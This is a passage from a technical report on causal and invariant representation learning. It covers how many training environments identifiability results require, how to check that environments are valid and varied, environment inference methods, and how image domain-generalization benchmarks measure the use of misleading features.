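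*Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) drops both linear assumptions. Its general theorem requires two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable, and the analyst has to know which environments form a pair. The analyst can then recover the variables up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. No method could remove these ambiguities, since a nonlinear mixing function can compensate for any change of units. With only two hidden variables, it is enough to have one perfect intervention on each, data without interventions, and a condition that excludes finely tuned coincidences.

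Newer work requires less of the environments. Varici, Acartürk and colleagues (2025), in *Score-based Causal Representation Learning*, also use two perfect interventions per variable for general mixing functions, but the analyst does not need to know which two environments intervene on the same variable. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, which uses the third-derivative conditions discussed earlier, does not require interventions on single variables.

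Here are the counts for ten variables. Nonlinear ICP is missing because it has no general count. Two environments can be enough, but only if they make every set that lacks a cause unstable.

| Result | What it assumes | Environments for 10 variables | What stays ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues (FAIR) | Observed variables; interventions on the right effects of Y | 2 | Irrelevant variables may remain |
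| Montagna and Locatello | Observed variables; every noise term changes | 3 | A transformation of each noise term |
| Khemakhem and colleagues, k = 1 | Hidden variables independent given u | 11 values of u | Order and a transformation of each variable; rotations if only Gaussian means change |
| Khemakhem and colleagues, k = 2 | The same, with two changing parameters per variable | 21 values of u | Order and a transformation of each variable |
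| Squires and colleagues | Linear mixing and linear hidden equations | 11 | Order and scale |
| Buchholz and colleagues | Nonlinear mixing; linear Gaussian hidden equations | 11 | Order and scale |
| Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Nonlinear mixing and nonlinear hidden equations | 20, in pairs | Order and a transformation of each variable |

The figures of 11 for the interventional results include one environment without interventions.

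### When the target's causes are enough

An analyst who wants only the causes of Y often needs less variety across environments. When the variables are observed, FAIR requires changes only in certain effects of Y. Montagna and Locatello recover the whole graph, but their method requires a change in the noise of every variable.

With hidden variables, a predictor only has to separate the causes from everything else. Suppose four of ten hidden variables are causes of Y. A representation can mix those four with each other, as long as the mixing is invertible, because the classifier can learn to use the mixed versions. Including any of the other six could make the prediction unstable. In the linear Gaussian model of Rosenfeld and colleagues, separating four invariant features from six environment-dependent ones takes seven environments, while recovering ten variables individually takes eleven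 in the model of Squires and colleagues. The two models differ, but the first task needs fewer environments mostly because its goal is easier.

For nonlinear mixtures, a goal more modest than recovering each hidden variable does not always require fewer environments. Bing and colleagues prove that the complete predictor, from input to Y, is unique even when its two parts are not. Their proof uses environments that each fix all the hidden variables at chosen values, so a predictor that is wrong at some combination of values can be detected in the environment with that combination. This requires an environment for every possible combination, which means infinitely many, far more than the interventional results require.

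Stable prediction is also not enough for someone who wants to act on the causes. In the earlier example with Y = Z1 + Z2 + noise, the substitutes A and B predict Y as well as the true causes do. If all four variables start at 0 and A is raised to 1 while B stays at 0, Y rises by 1 on average, as the model predicts. But Z1 is still 0, and Z2 has risen to 1. An analyst who mistook A for Z1 would therefore be wrong about which cause to change, even though the forecast was correct.

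## Checking whether the environments are valid and varied enough

Most guarantees for invariant prediction require the environments to be both valid and varied enough. Environments are valid if the mechanism behind the target, Y, is the same in all of them, and varied enough if every misleading relation changes somewhere among them. Identical environments are valid but not varied, while environments that differ in every respect have no stable relation to find.

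### Splitting and pooling

How an analyst groups the data affects both the validity and the variety of the environments. Suppose two hospitals supply scans from 2024 and 2025, and technicians at both marked most scans of sick patients in 2024 but few in 2025. If each hospital is an environment, both environments contain the same mix of years, so the mark's relationship to the disease looks stable. Treating each year as an environment instead reveals the change. But if both hospitals also adopted a new definition of the disease in 2025, splitting by year makes the environments invalid, and the true causes may fail the stability test too.

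Peters and colleagues show that pooling environments is safe when the mechanism behind Y never changes, because a mixture of valid environments is also valid. The only drawback is then losing contrasts between environments. Splitting the data more finely adds contrasts, but each split may also separate data in which the mechanism differs. An analyst who is unsure can try several groupings and combine the results, but must then test each grouping at a stricter level, for example 0.5% with ten groupings and an overall error rate of 5%.

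### What the stability tests can reveal

ICP can return no variables for two different reasons, and the analyst can tell them apart only by looking at which sets passed.

If no set of features passes, either some environment changed the mechanism behind Y or the model is wrong, for instance because a cause is missing from the data or a linear test was applied to a curved relation. The test results alone don't show which. If a set passes once the analyst leaves out one particular hospital, that hospital is worth investigating. Background knowledge can also help find invalid environments. In the yeast experiments, Peters and colleagues knew which gene each experiment had deleted, so they could leave out any experiment that had deleted the target gene.

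A very low significance level can hide this warning. The yeast analysis covered 1,479 deleted genes with an overall error rate of 1%, so each test used a level of about 0.0007%. At that level, a badly fitting set with a p-value of 0.1% still passes. Peters and colleagues therefore made predictions only for genes whose best-fitting set had a p-value above 10%.

In the other case, several sets pass but have no variable in common. This usually happens because the environments vary too little or there is too little data. It can also happen when two candidate causes are nearly interchangeable, like the child mortality rates in the fertility data, or when none of the observed variables causes Y.

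Some sets of variables can pass even when the environments are invalid. Suppose that X1 and all the noise terms have variance 1, and that X2 = Y + noise in both environments. In one environment Y = X1 + noise, and in the other Y = −X1 + noise. The effect of X1 on Y has reversed, but Y has variance 2 in both, so the empty set and {X2} pass while {X1} fails. ICP reports no variables, as it can also do when the environments vary too little. EILLS, which picks the most predictive stable set, returns X2, an effect of Y.

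### Measuring variety

The linear bounds for IRM require more environments than environment-dependent dimensions, but analysts don't observe how many such dimensions there are. In the Gaussian model, they can measure how many dimensions the differences between the environments' class means span. If 20 environments differ in only 6 dimensions, there may be just 6 environment-dependent dimensions, or there may be a seventh that happened not to change in any of the 20 and so looks exactly like an invariant feature.

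For linear prediction with two environments, Berarducci, Lembo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction*, give a condition that the analyst can compute. The idea is to look for weights b whose prediction error has the same average product with each input in both environments. These weights solve

Gb = Z,

where G is the difference between the two environments in the average products of the inputs with each other, and Z is the difference in the average products of the inputs with Y. If G has full rank, meaning that the environments differ in every direction of the input space, there is exactly one solution.

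The three environments from the ICP example illustrate this. In the baseline, Y = X1 + noise, X2 = Y + noise, and X1 and the noise terms all have variance 1. The "wide X1" environment raises the variance of X1 to 4, and the "noisy X2" environment raises the variance of the noise in X2 to 4.

| Environments compared | Equations | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline and wide X1 | 3b1 + 3b2 = 3 (twice) | Any weights that add up to 1 |
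| Baseline and noisy X2 | 3b2 = 0 | b2 = 0, with any b1 |
| Wide X1 and noisy X2 | 3b1 + 3b2 = 3 and 3b1 = 3 | b1 = 1, b2 = 0 |

Only the last pair has full rank, and its solution is the causal one. With real data, sampling noise makes almost any estimate of G invertible, so the analyst should check whether the estimate's eigenvalues are clearly different from zero relative to their sampling error. Berarducci and colleagues note that G itself can be singular when an intervention affects only a few variables.

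Full rank checks only whether the environments are varied enough, not whether they are valid. In one of their examples, the second environment shifts Y directly, and a hidden variable affects both X1 and Y. The true causal weights are 1 on X1 and 0 on X2, but the estimated weights are 0.44 and −0.92.

### Why success on the training environments is not enough

A feature can be stable in every training environment and unstable in the next one. Kamath and colleagues prove this for their two-bit version of Colored MNIST, where X1 represents the digit and X2 the colour. A parameter θ between 0 and 1 sets the two error rates:

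- For θ up to 1/4, X1 is wrong 10% of the time, and the error rate of X2 rises from 0% to 30%.
- For θ above 1/4, the error rate of X1 rises from 10% to 100%, and X2 stays at 30%.

Both error rates change continuously. X1 looks perfectly invariant even if the analyst trains on all of the infinitely many environments with θ below 1/4, but at θ = 0.85 predictions from X1 are wrong 82% of the time.

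This is their Proposition 7. Proposition 8 is the guarantee described earlier, that almost any two environments are enough if the probabilities are analytic functions of θ and there are finitely many possible inputs and labels.

The proof relies on having finitely many cases to check. A representation sorts the possible inputs into groups, and it is invariant if the average of Y within each group is the same in every environment. For example, two variables with three values each have nine combinations, which can form 511 possible groups. For each group, the average of Y is a ratio of two analytic functions of θ. If that ratio is not constant, the probability that two randomly chosen environments give the same value is zero. Since there are finitely many groups, the probability that this happens for any group with a non-constant ratio is also zero.

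The argument fails with continuous inputs because there are infinitely many groups. In the earlier Gaussian example, a misleading combination of two features passed in both training environments. Kamath and colleagues' proof for continuous inputs requires infinitely many training environments.

Proposition 8 is of little practical help with digital images, even though they technically take finitely many values. It assumes unlimited data, and two environments might differ so slightly that no realistic sample would show the difference. The assumption that the probabilities are analytic also covers unobserved environments, so the training data cannot confirm it.

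Even when the training environments identify the invariant predictors, IRM can choose one that does worse in other environments. In Kamath and colleagues' earlier example with two invariant predictors, a parameter θ between −1/6 and 1/3 sets how often X2 is zero. The predictor based on X1 has a loss of 0.47 everywhere, while the one based on X2 has a loss of 0.47 + 0.09θ. IRM chooses X2 if every training environment has a negative θ, although X1 does better when θ is positive. Almost any two training environments identify both predictors, so more variety among negative values of θ would not change the choice.

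A stricter rule, which requires the joint distribution of the feature and Y to be the same in every environment, would select X1. But no feature can satisfy that rule if Y is more common in some environments than in others. Kamath and colleagues conclude that the right notion of invariance depends on what the analyst knows about the whole set of possible environments.

### Making environments from unlabelled data

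Many datasets do not record which environment each example came from. Peters and colleagues suggest splitting the data on a variable that Y does not influence, such as one whose value was fixed before Y occurred. In a structural equation model with no hidden common causes, the distribution of Y given its direct causes is the same in every group, so the split is valid. A valid split may still not provide enough variety, and they leave open which causes it would identify.

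Splitting the data by an effect of Y creates invalid environments. In the baseline environment above, Y averages 0 when X1 = 0. If the analyst splits the data by whether X2, an effect of Y, is positive, Y averages 0.56 in one group and −0.56 in the other at the same value of X1. The relationship between Y and its true cause, X1, then looks unstable, although the mechanism that generates Y has not changed.

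Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel avoid the need for a splitting variable by using the mistakes of a trained model. Their method, EIIL, comes from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020). It has two stages, which *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023) also describes:

1. Take a reference classifier, usually one from ordinary training, and find the split of the examples into two groups that makes it violate the invariance condition as much as possible. Each example has its own adjustable probability of belonging to each group.
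2. Run IRM or a similar method on the two groups.

In the pooled Colored MNIST data, colour matches the label 85% of the time and the digit matches it 75% of the time. If the reference classifier uses colour, the most damaging split puts the examples whose colour matches their label in one group and the rest in the other. The relationship between colour and label then reverses from one group to the other, while the digit still matches the label 75% of the time in both. An invariance method will therefore drop colour and keep the digit.

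EIIL works only if its reference classifier relies on the misleading feature. Creager and colleagues varied the amount of label noise, which changes what ordinary training learns, and found that EIIL's success depended on the resulting reference classifier. EIIL worked well at every noise level when the reference was a hand-coded colour classifier, but an analyst could build one only by already knowing that colour was the problem. They also suggest choosing a reference classifier that does much worse on validation data from a different distribution, which requires some data from a second environment.

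### Why unlabelled data need extra information

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, prove that no method can solve this problem in general from inputs and labels alone. They give two processes with two bits, X1 and X2, and two equally large environments:

- X1 causes Y and matches it 75% of the time in both environments. X2 is an effect that matches Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other.
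- X2 causes Y and matches it 85% of the time in both environments. X1 is an effect that matches Y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

Once the environments are pooled, the two processes have the same distribution. In both, X1 matches Y 75% of the time and X2 matches it 85% of the time, independently of each other given Y. A method that uses only the pooled data will give the same answer for both processes, so it must be wrong about at least one. Lin and colleagues extend this to other distributions in their Theorem 1, which shows that a different process, with different invariant features, could always have produced the same pooled data.

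They tested this on images. The first process is Colored MNIST, with X1 as the digit and X2 as the colour. For the second, they built a dataset called MCOLOR, in which colour is the invariant feature. The test accuracies were:

| Method | Knows the environments? | Colored MNIST | MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

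EIIL's success on Colored MNIST therefore comes from a built-in preference that happens to suit that dataset.

The ZIN method uses extra information, Z, recorded with each example, such as the time or place. One network assigns examples to environments using only Z, and is trained to make the predictor look as unstable as possible. At the same time, the predictor is trained to be accurate and stable in those environments. The penalty for instability is how much the error would fall if each environment had its own classifier.

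For a version that selects among observed features, they prove that ZIN finds the invariant ones under two conditions, which correspond to validity and variety:

- **Validity:** once the invariant features are known, no split based on Z gives any further information about Y.
- **Variety:** for every environment-dependent feature, some split based on Z changes its relation to Y.

Under some further assumptions, both conditions are also necessary. ZIN discards some invariant features if the first fails and keeps some misleading ones if the second fails. The first condition rules out using Y itself as Z, because splitting by label makes every feature look unstable. It also rules out assigning each example to an environment freely, as EIIL does, because the resulting split can reproduce the labels.

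In a simulation, the invariant feature predicted the outcome correctly 90% of the time. A misleading feature did so 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. With time as Z, ZIN's lowest accuracy over four test environments was 85.4%, almost the same as the 85.5% for IRM with the true environments. Ordinary training scored 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%. In another simulation, the misleading feature changed along only one of two coordinates. ZIN's lowest accuracy was 77% with that coordinate as Z and 17% with the other.

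Analysts can't confirm the validity condition from the data, because checking it requires knowing the invariant features. They have to argue from background knowledge that Z neither directly affects Y nor responds to it, which can be hard to judge. Lin and colleagues classified land cover from satellite measurements and tested on Africa. ZIN's accuracy was 66.1% with location as Z and 62.5% with climate variables as Z, compared with 58.3% for ordinary training. They attribute the lower accuracy with climate variables to climate itself helping to predict land cover. ZIN also has no guarantee when a nonlinear function has mixed the features together.

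### Protection against limited shifts

An analyst whose environments are not varied enough to identify the causes can aim for a predictor that withstands shifts up to a certain size. Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues published in 2021, does this for linear models. It uses an observed source of variation, the anchor, which can be the environment label. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, summarize the method. It splits the prediction error into a part that is a linear function of the anchor and a part that is uncorrelated with it, and minimizes

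average squared uncorrelated part + γ × average squared anchor part.

With γ = 1, this is ordinary regression. A larger γ puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor. The resulting coefficients minimize the worst-case error over shifts in the directions the anchor has already produced, provided the shifts' mean square is at most γ times that in the training data.

The earlier example in which each environment adds its own shift to X2, an effect of Y, shows the trade-off. Suppose the shift has variance 1 in training, as the noise terms do. Anchor regression then gives X1 the weight (1+γ)/(2+γ) and X2 the weight 1/(2+γ). The mean squared errors for new shifts of different sizes are:

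| Predictor | Shift variance 1 | Shift variance 10 | Shift variance 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 0.67 | 1.67 | 11.67 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 10) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 1.54 |
| X1 alone (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The predictor with γ = 10 is the best choice if the shift's variance can be anything up to 10. For larger shifts, it can do worse than a predictor that uses the true cause. Anchor regression does not need full validity, because the anchor may affect Y directly, but it assumes that the linear equations stay the same. It also gives no protection against shifts in directions that did not vary in training.

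Berarducci and colleagues drop the assumption of a shared linear model. Their version of causal regularization, from November 2026, needs two environments in which the inputs and Y have finite variances. The environments may have different causal graphs. The method minimizes the average error in the two environments plus γ times a penalty for moving away from the solution of Gb = Z. They prove that this sum is exactly the worst-case error over all distributions whose average squares and products stay within a limit set by the training average and the observed difference between the environments. The limit grows with γ.

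The guarantee is about prediction, and the resulting predictor may use no causes. In the report's first example, where s is the variance of both X1 and the noise in Y, the environments with s = 10 and s = 20 give the equations 10b1 + 10b2 = 10 and 10b1 + 20b2 = 20. The solution is b1 = 0 and b2 = 1, so as γ grows, the method moves towards using only the effect, X2. Using X2 makes sense if only s will change, because predicting Y from X2 then gives an error of 1 at every s, while predicting it from X1 gives an error of s. But the predictor would fail if an intervention changed X2.

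Berarducci and colleagues need more assumptions for the solution to be causal. G must have full rank, and the average of Y given its causes must be the same linear function in every environment. The average product of each input with the remaining error must also stay the same. The example breaks this last condition because the average product of X2 with the noise in Y is s, which changes between environments.

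The user also has to choose γ. Berarducci and colleagues choose it by cross-validation, which measures stability on held-out data from the same two environments, so it cannot show how large future shifts will be.

### Replacing variety with an assumption

Yang and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, needs only one environment. It assumes that Y = g(X) + noise, where g is the causal function and the noise is independent of g(X). The causal predictor's average squared error is then the same whether its prediction is high or low. The method creates synthetic environments by giving more weight to examples with certain predicted values, and penalizes a predictor if its error differs between these environments.

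Other predictors can pass this check too. To single out the causal one, Yang and colleagues also assume orthogonality, meaning that every predictor whose error is constant in this sense is uncorrelated with the noise in Y. Under this assumption, the causal function has the lowest error among the predictors that pass.

The assumption fails whenever the inputs and Y are jointly Gaussian and ordinary regression differs from the causal function. Ordinary regression then passes the check, because its errors are independent of the inputs, and it has a lower error than the causal predictor. With only the s = 10 environment of the first example, the method would therefore return the ordinary regression weights of 0.091 on the cause and 0.909 on the effect, no matter how strong the penalty is. A hidden common cause can also break the assumption.

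Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a predictor's error is constant, but no test can check orthogonality from a single distribution. Even without assuming orthogonality, the method offers some protection when the mix of inputs changes in a way that depends on the predictions. It does not protect against changes in the relation between the inputs and Y, which are the changes that make environment-dependent features misleading.

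## What image classification shows

Most image datasets have far fewer environments than the general theorems require. It is also hard to tell whether their environments differ in the right ways, or whether a method that found the invariant features would score better on their tests.

### How many environments the datasets have

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a test suite with seven image datasets. For each dataset, DomainBed trains models on all environments but one and tests them on the remaining one. WILDS, which Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released in 2021, collects data with natural shifts, including tissue slides from several hospitals (Camelyon17) and wildlife camera photos (iWildCam).

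The last column below applies the linear bound of Rosenfeld and colleagues, under which IRM needs more training environments than there are environment-dependent dimensions.

| Dataset | What distinguishes the environments | Training environments | Most environment-dependent dimensions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | How often colour matches the label | 2 | 1 |
| Rotated MNIST | Angle of rotation | 5 | 4 |
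| VLCS | Source photo collection | 3 | 2 |
| PACS | Style, such as photo or sketch | 3 | 2 |
| Office-Home | Style, such as clip art or product photo | 3 | 2 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | 3 | 2 |
| DomainNet | Style, such as painting or quick drawing | 5 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 3 | 2 |
| iWildCam | Camera | 243 | 242 |

The earlier example with 45 environment-dependent dimensions needs 46 environments. Only iWildCam has that many.

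Even these figures assume a linear mixture, which a photograph is not. An analyst might apply the linear theorems to the output of a pretrained network, hoping that the network has already undone the nonlinear part. ResNet-50, which DomainBed uses for all but the two MNIST datasets, outputs 2,048 features. With that many features and a representation of rank 10, the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues requires at least 2,243 environments, although fewer would be enough if the features varied in fewer dimensions.

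The multi-class version of ISR makes better use of a few environments by comparing each class's average across them separately. PACS has seven classes and three training environments, which give up to 14 differences between environments in class averages. DomainNet has 345 classes and five training environments, which give up to 1,380. But turning a photograph into a sketch removes colour and fine texture from every class in much the same way, so the differences may span far fewer dimensions than these totals.

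### Why many cameras may supply little variety

Many wildlife cameras use an infrared flash, which makes their night pictures black and white. Suppose all 243 training cameras are of this kind. Nocturnal species then appear mostly in black-and-white pictures at every location, so the link between those species and the lack of colour looks stable. It would fail on a camera with a white flash, which takes colour pictures at night. Adding one such camera to the training set could expose the problem, but adding another hundred infrared cameras would not, because their pictures would show the same link.

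The opposite situation, in which each camera has its own background, is also a problem. Each new camera then adds an environment-dependent feature as well as an environment, so the number of environments never exceeds the number of features. This is a larger version of the earlier example in which two features, each useful in only one environment, combined into one that looked stable. A camera also provides no evidence about species it never photographs, so the number of useful environments for a rare species may be much smaller than 243.

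On Colored MNIST, the benefit of adding an environment depends on which one is added. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence* (2022) starts from the usual three environments, one of which reverses the link between colour and label. Adding a fourth with the usual link left accuracy in the worst environment far below the median. When the fourth had a reversed link instead, accuracy in the worst environment was much closer to the median.

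### Does the image cause its label?

Which features stay stable depends on how the images were labeled. Annotators label most photographs by looking at them and recording what they show, so the image is a cause of the label. If annotators follow the same rule everywhere, only the mix of images changes between environments. This is called covariate shift, and the IRM penalty brings no benefit under it.

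Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise write that, in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the distribution of images but probably carries no information about how images map to labels. If so, a representation that keeps the entire image already satisfies the exact IRM constraint, so the constraint does not favor discarding the background. A classifier can still learn to rely on grass, because a limited training set contains few cows on beaches and so provides little information about how to classify them. An invariance constraint does not directly address this lack of coverage.

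Medical labels often have a different origin. If a biopsy supplies the label for an X-ray, the disease affects both the image and the biopsy result, and the X-ray does not influence the biopsy. The stable relation may then run from the disease to the image. Suppose a shadow appears on 90% of X-rays of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and that the biopsy is always right. In a clinic where half the patients are ill, a patient with a shadow has a 90% chance of having the disease. Where 5% are ill, the chance is 32%. Because the average label given the shadow differs between the clinics, IRM would reject the shadow even though it is a good medical sign. The methods ISR and MRI, which compare features or predictions given the label, would accept it.

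Those methods can fail when annotators supply the labels. If one camera photographs zebras from close up and another from far away, their pictures labelled "zebra" differ even though the annotators apply the same rule. A method that compares class averages may then discard features that the annotators used.

Many datasets probably fall between the two cases. A radiologist may label an X-ray after reading the patient's record, so the label depends on both the image and other evidence of the disease. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a dataset in which X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the diagnosis, so it is no help with patients whom doctors have not yet diagnosed. A simple split into animal and background does not work for medical images like these,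 because the tube is a prominent object and strongly related to the disease.

### The DomainBed comparison

Before 2020, papers on prediction in new environments used different networks, datasets and tuning procedures, so their results were hard to compare. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran nine methods under the same conditions. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every held-out environment and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

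They also compared three rules for choosing among the 20 settings:

- **Training-environment validation** picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-out examples from the training environments. It assumes that the test environment resembles them.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains without each training environment in turn and averages the accuracy on the missing ones. It assumes that all environments, including the test one, come from a common distribution.
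- **Oracle selection** uses held-out examples from the test environment itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider this a valid benchmark, and they limit it to one query per setting, with no early stopping.

The accuracies of ordinary training (ERM) and IRM under the first and third rules were:

| Dataset | ERM, training validation | IRM, training validation | ERM, oracle | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
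| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 97.9% | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 78.1% | 77.8% | 77.1% |
| PACS | 85.7% | 84.4% | 87.1% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 66.6% | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 47.9% | 52.7% | 50.9% |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 35.7% | 41.6% | 36.0% |
| Average | 67.0% | 66.0% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

With leave-one-environment-out validation, ERM averaged 63.8% accuracy and IRM 62.9%. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three validation rules.

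The differences between these averages come mostly from two unusual datasets. DomainNet accounts for most of IRM's one-point deficit under training-environment validation, and Colored MNIST accounts for all of IRM's small lead under oracle selection. Without Colored MNIST, the oracle averages would be about 71% for ERM and 69% for IRM. So IRM had a clear advantage only on the dataset that Arjovsky and colleagues built to demonstrate IRM, and only when the experimenter could use the test environment to choose the settings.

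Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete. They do not claim that the other methods could never beat ERM. They suspect that their ERM results, which exceeded the best published averages on four datasets, owe much to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation. Augmentation is a way to remove features. Randomly changing the colours of training pictures, for example, makes the network less likely to rely on exact colours. Augmentation does not require variety between environments, but the analyst must already know which features to disturb.

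Small differences in these tables deserve little weight. *Preserving Silent Features for Domain Generalization* (2024) lists two ERM results for Terra Incognita, an average of 53.0% and 48.6% from its own reproduction. These differ by 4.4 points, while the first is 2.5 points above the 50.5% listed for IRM. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, also warn that information about the test data may leak into the standard evaluation procedure.

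### Large pretrained models

By 2025, most leading methods started from a network pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images, usually a version of CLIP, which learns to match images with text. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, compared such methods on five of the DomainBed datasets, leaving out the two based on MNIST.

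They also divided the test pictures by how well the pretrained network already matched each one with the text of its correct label. Pictures with a similarity score of at least 0.21 counted as well aligned and those below it as poorly aligned. They removed pictures with very low scores, because many had wrong labels, and those with very high scores, which often contained the label as written text. The average accuracies were:

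| Method | All pictures | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | Terra Incognita, all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 71.5% | 79.0% | 48.1% | 33.2% |
| ERM | 65.5% | 71.1% | 47.0% | 39.0% |
| CORAL | 65.0% | 70.6% | 45.8% | 39.6% |
| MIRO | 75.0% | 81.7% | 52.4% | 54.3% |
| CLIPood | 78.1% | 84.7% | 57.1% | 58.5% |
| Training that includes the test environment | 86.8% | 91.0% | 75.8% | 92.4% |

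Ordinary training (ERM) no longer performs best in this comparison. It even made the pretrained model worse on average, probably because it overwrote useful features. The methods that beat it did so mainly by staying close to the pretrained model. MIRO keeps the network's internal features similar to the original ones, and CLIPood averages the new weights with the old. CORAL, which matches the covariances of the features across training environments, did slightly worse than ERM. The comparison did not include IRM. The results show that preserving pretrained features helps, but they provide no evidence that any method found causal ones.

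All the methods did much worse on the poorly aligned pictures. In these, the surroundings often overshadow the labelled object, as when a car takes up a small part of a view of historic buildings. Some of the drop occurred because these pictures are harder, since even a model trained on the test environment fell from 91.0% to 75.8%. But the gap between CLIPood and that model also grew, from 6 to 19 points. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly use features the network learned in pretraining and learn few new general features from the training environments.

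Pretraining also changes what counts as a new environment. When DomainBed holds out sketches, a network pretrained on web data has probably already seen millions of them. To measure this overlap, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) labelled 19,000 web pictures by hand as natural images, renditions (such as drawings and paintings) or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 7.9% of the roughly 200 million pictures in a web dataset used to train CLIP models, or about 16 million, were renditions. In ImageNet, the usual training set for older networks, at least 0.4% were.

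An earlier study removed near-duplicates of the test pictures from CLIP's web training data and found that CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues show that this left most other renditions in the data. When they trained CLIP on 57 million natural images only, it did noticeably worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles therefore came from having seen those styles in training.

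For a pretrained model, the environment counts in the first table are too low, and the true number is unknown. Web data may contain cows on beaches, in snow and in cartoons, the kind of variety the theorems require. But nobody has labelled these environments or checked that every misleading feature varies across them. Clip art is common on the web, and Teterwak and colleagues found that most of DomainNet's clip art was well aligned. Pictures from wildlife cameras are probably much rarer. On Terra Incognita, CLIPood was still 34 points behind a model that was also trained on the test location, although that model could have benefited from learning the local background.

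*Geometric Rate–Distortion Invariance for Domain Generalization* (ICML 2026) continues the work on explicit invariance. It represents each class in each environment as a low-dimensional subspace of the network's features. Training aligns each class's subspaces across environments, and a second term controls their complexity so that they don't collapse and lose the differences between classes. Removing either part made the method less reliable. The paper describes its DomainBed results as competitive with strong baselines, which is a weaker claim than clearly outperforming them. It also proves that the method is stable with finite samples when shifts are bounded, but this does not show that the aligned features are causes of the label.

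Newer models that combine vision and language also use misleading features. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two of them, with 11 billion and 7 billion parameters, on questions about pictures with misleading correlations, then tested them on types of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on these new types rose as the fine-tuning data covered more types, which suggests that variety helps even when the correlation is new. But accuracy on ordinary pictures fell, so the models may have partly learned to avoid the obvious answer instead of looking at the right object.

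### Tests that reward the wrong features

A benchmark can measure the value of discarding environment-dependent features only if relying on them hurts performance in its test environment. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most popular benchmarks don't meet this requirement.

The earlier Gaussian example, in which ordinary training combines an invariant feature (mean 0.5) with a misleading one (mean 0.71), shows how large the change has to be. The accuracy depends on the misleading feature's mean in the test environment:

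| Misleading feature in the test environment | Both features | Invariant feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (0.71) | 81% | 69% |
| Half as strong (0.35) | 72% | 69% |
| No relation to the label (0) | 61% | 69% |
| Reversed (−0.71) | 39% | 69% |

Dropping the misleading feature helps only when its mean falls below about 0.26, a loss of almost two thirds of its strength. In the second row, the feature clearly varies with the environment, but a method that correctly removed it would do worse than ordinary training. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a related workshop paper, gives a similar general condition: the misleading correlation must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

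Salaudeen and colleagues connect this to "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that do better in the training environments also do better in new ones. In the first row of the table, relying on the misleading feature improves accuracy in both training and test environments. In the last row, it improves training accuracy but lowers test accuracy. A strong positive correlation across many models is therefore a warning that the test may not penalize reliance on misleading features. Salaudeen and colleagues prove that the pattern disappears when the test meets their conditions.

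Their audit of leading datasets found the pattern in most of them. Stanford HAI says the audit included image datasets from both DomainBed and WILDS. *Accuracy on the Line* had already reported a strong correlation for wildlife pictures in iWildCam. So iWildCam, which has by far the most cameras in the first table, may also be a poor test of invariance, because its new cameras do not make the misleading features harmful enough. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that disrupt existing correlations.

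*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a positive correlation over a whole test set can hide groups of pictures for which the correlation is negative. For example, MIT LIDS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine learning metrics* reports that chest X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with pleural conditions. The paper's method, OODSelect, searches for such groups, and those it found sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Because OODSelect looks for groups with this property, finding a small one would not be surprising. Large groups, and groups whose pictures have something recognizable in common, are better evidence that some standard datasets contain useful tests that average accuracy hides.

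These arguments do not show that invariant predictors would do better in ordinary use. If most of the old correlations usually hold in new hospitals or with new cameras, a benchmark on which they improve scores is realistic, and discarding them lowers accuracy. The case for invariance is stronger when a correlation could plausibly reverse and a mistake would be serious, as with the chest tube.

### Causal predictors on named variables

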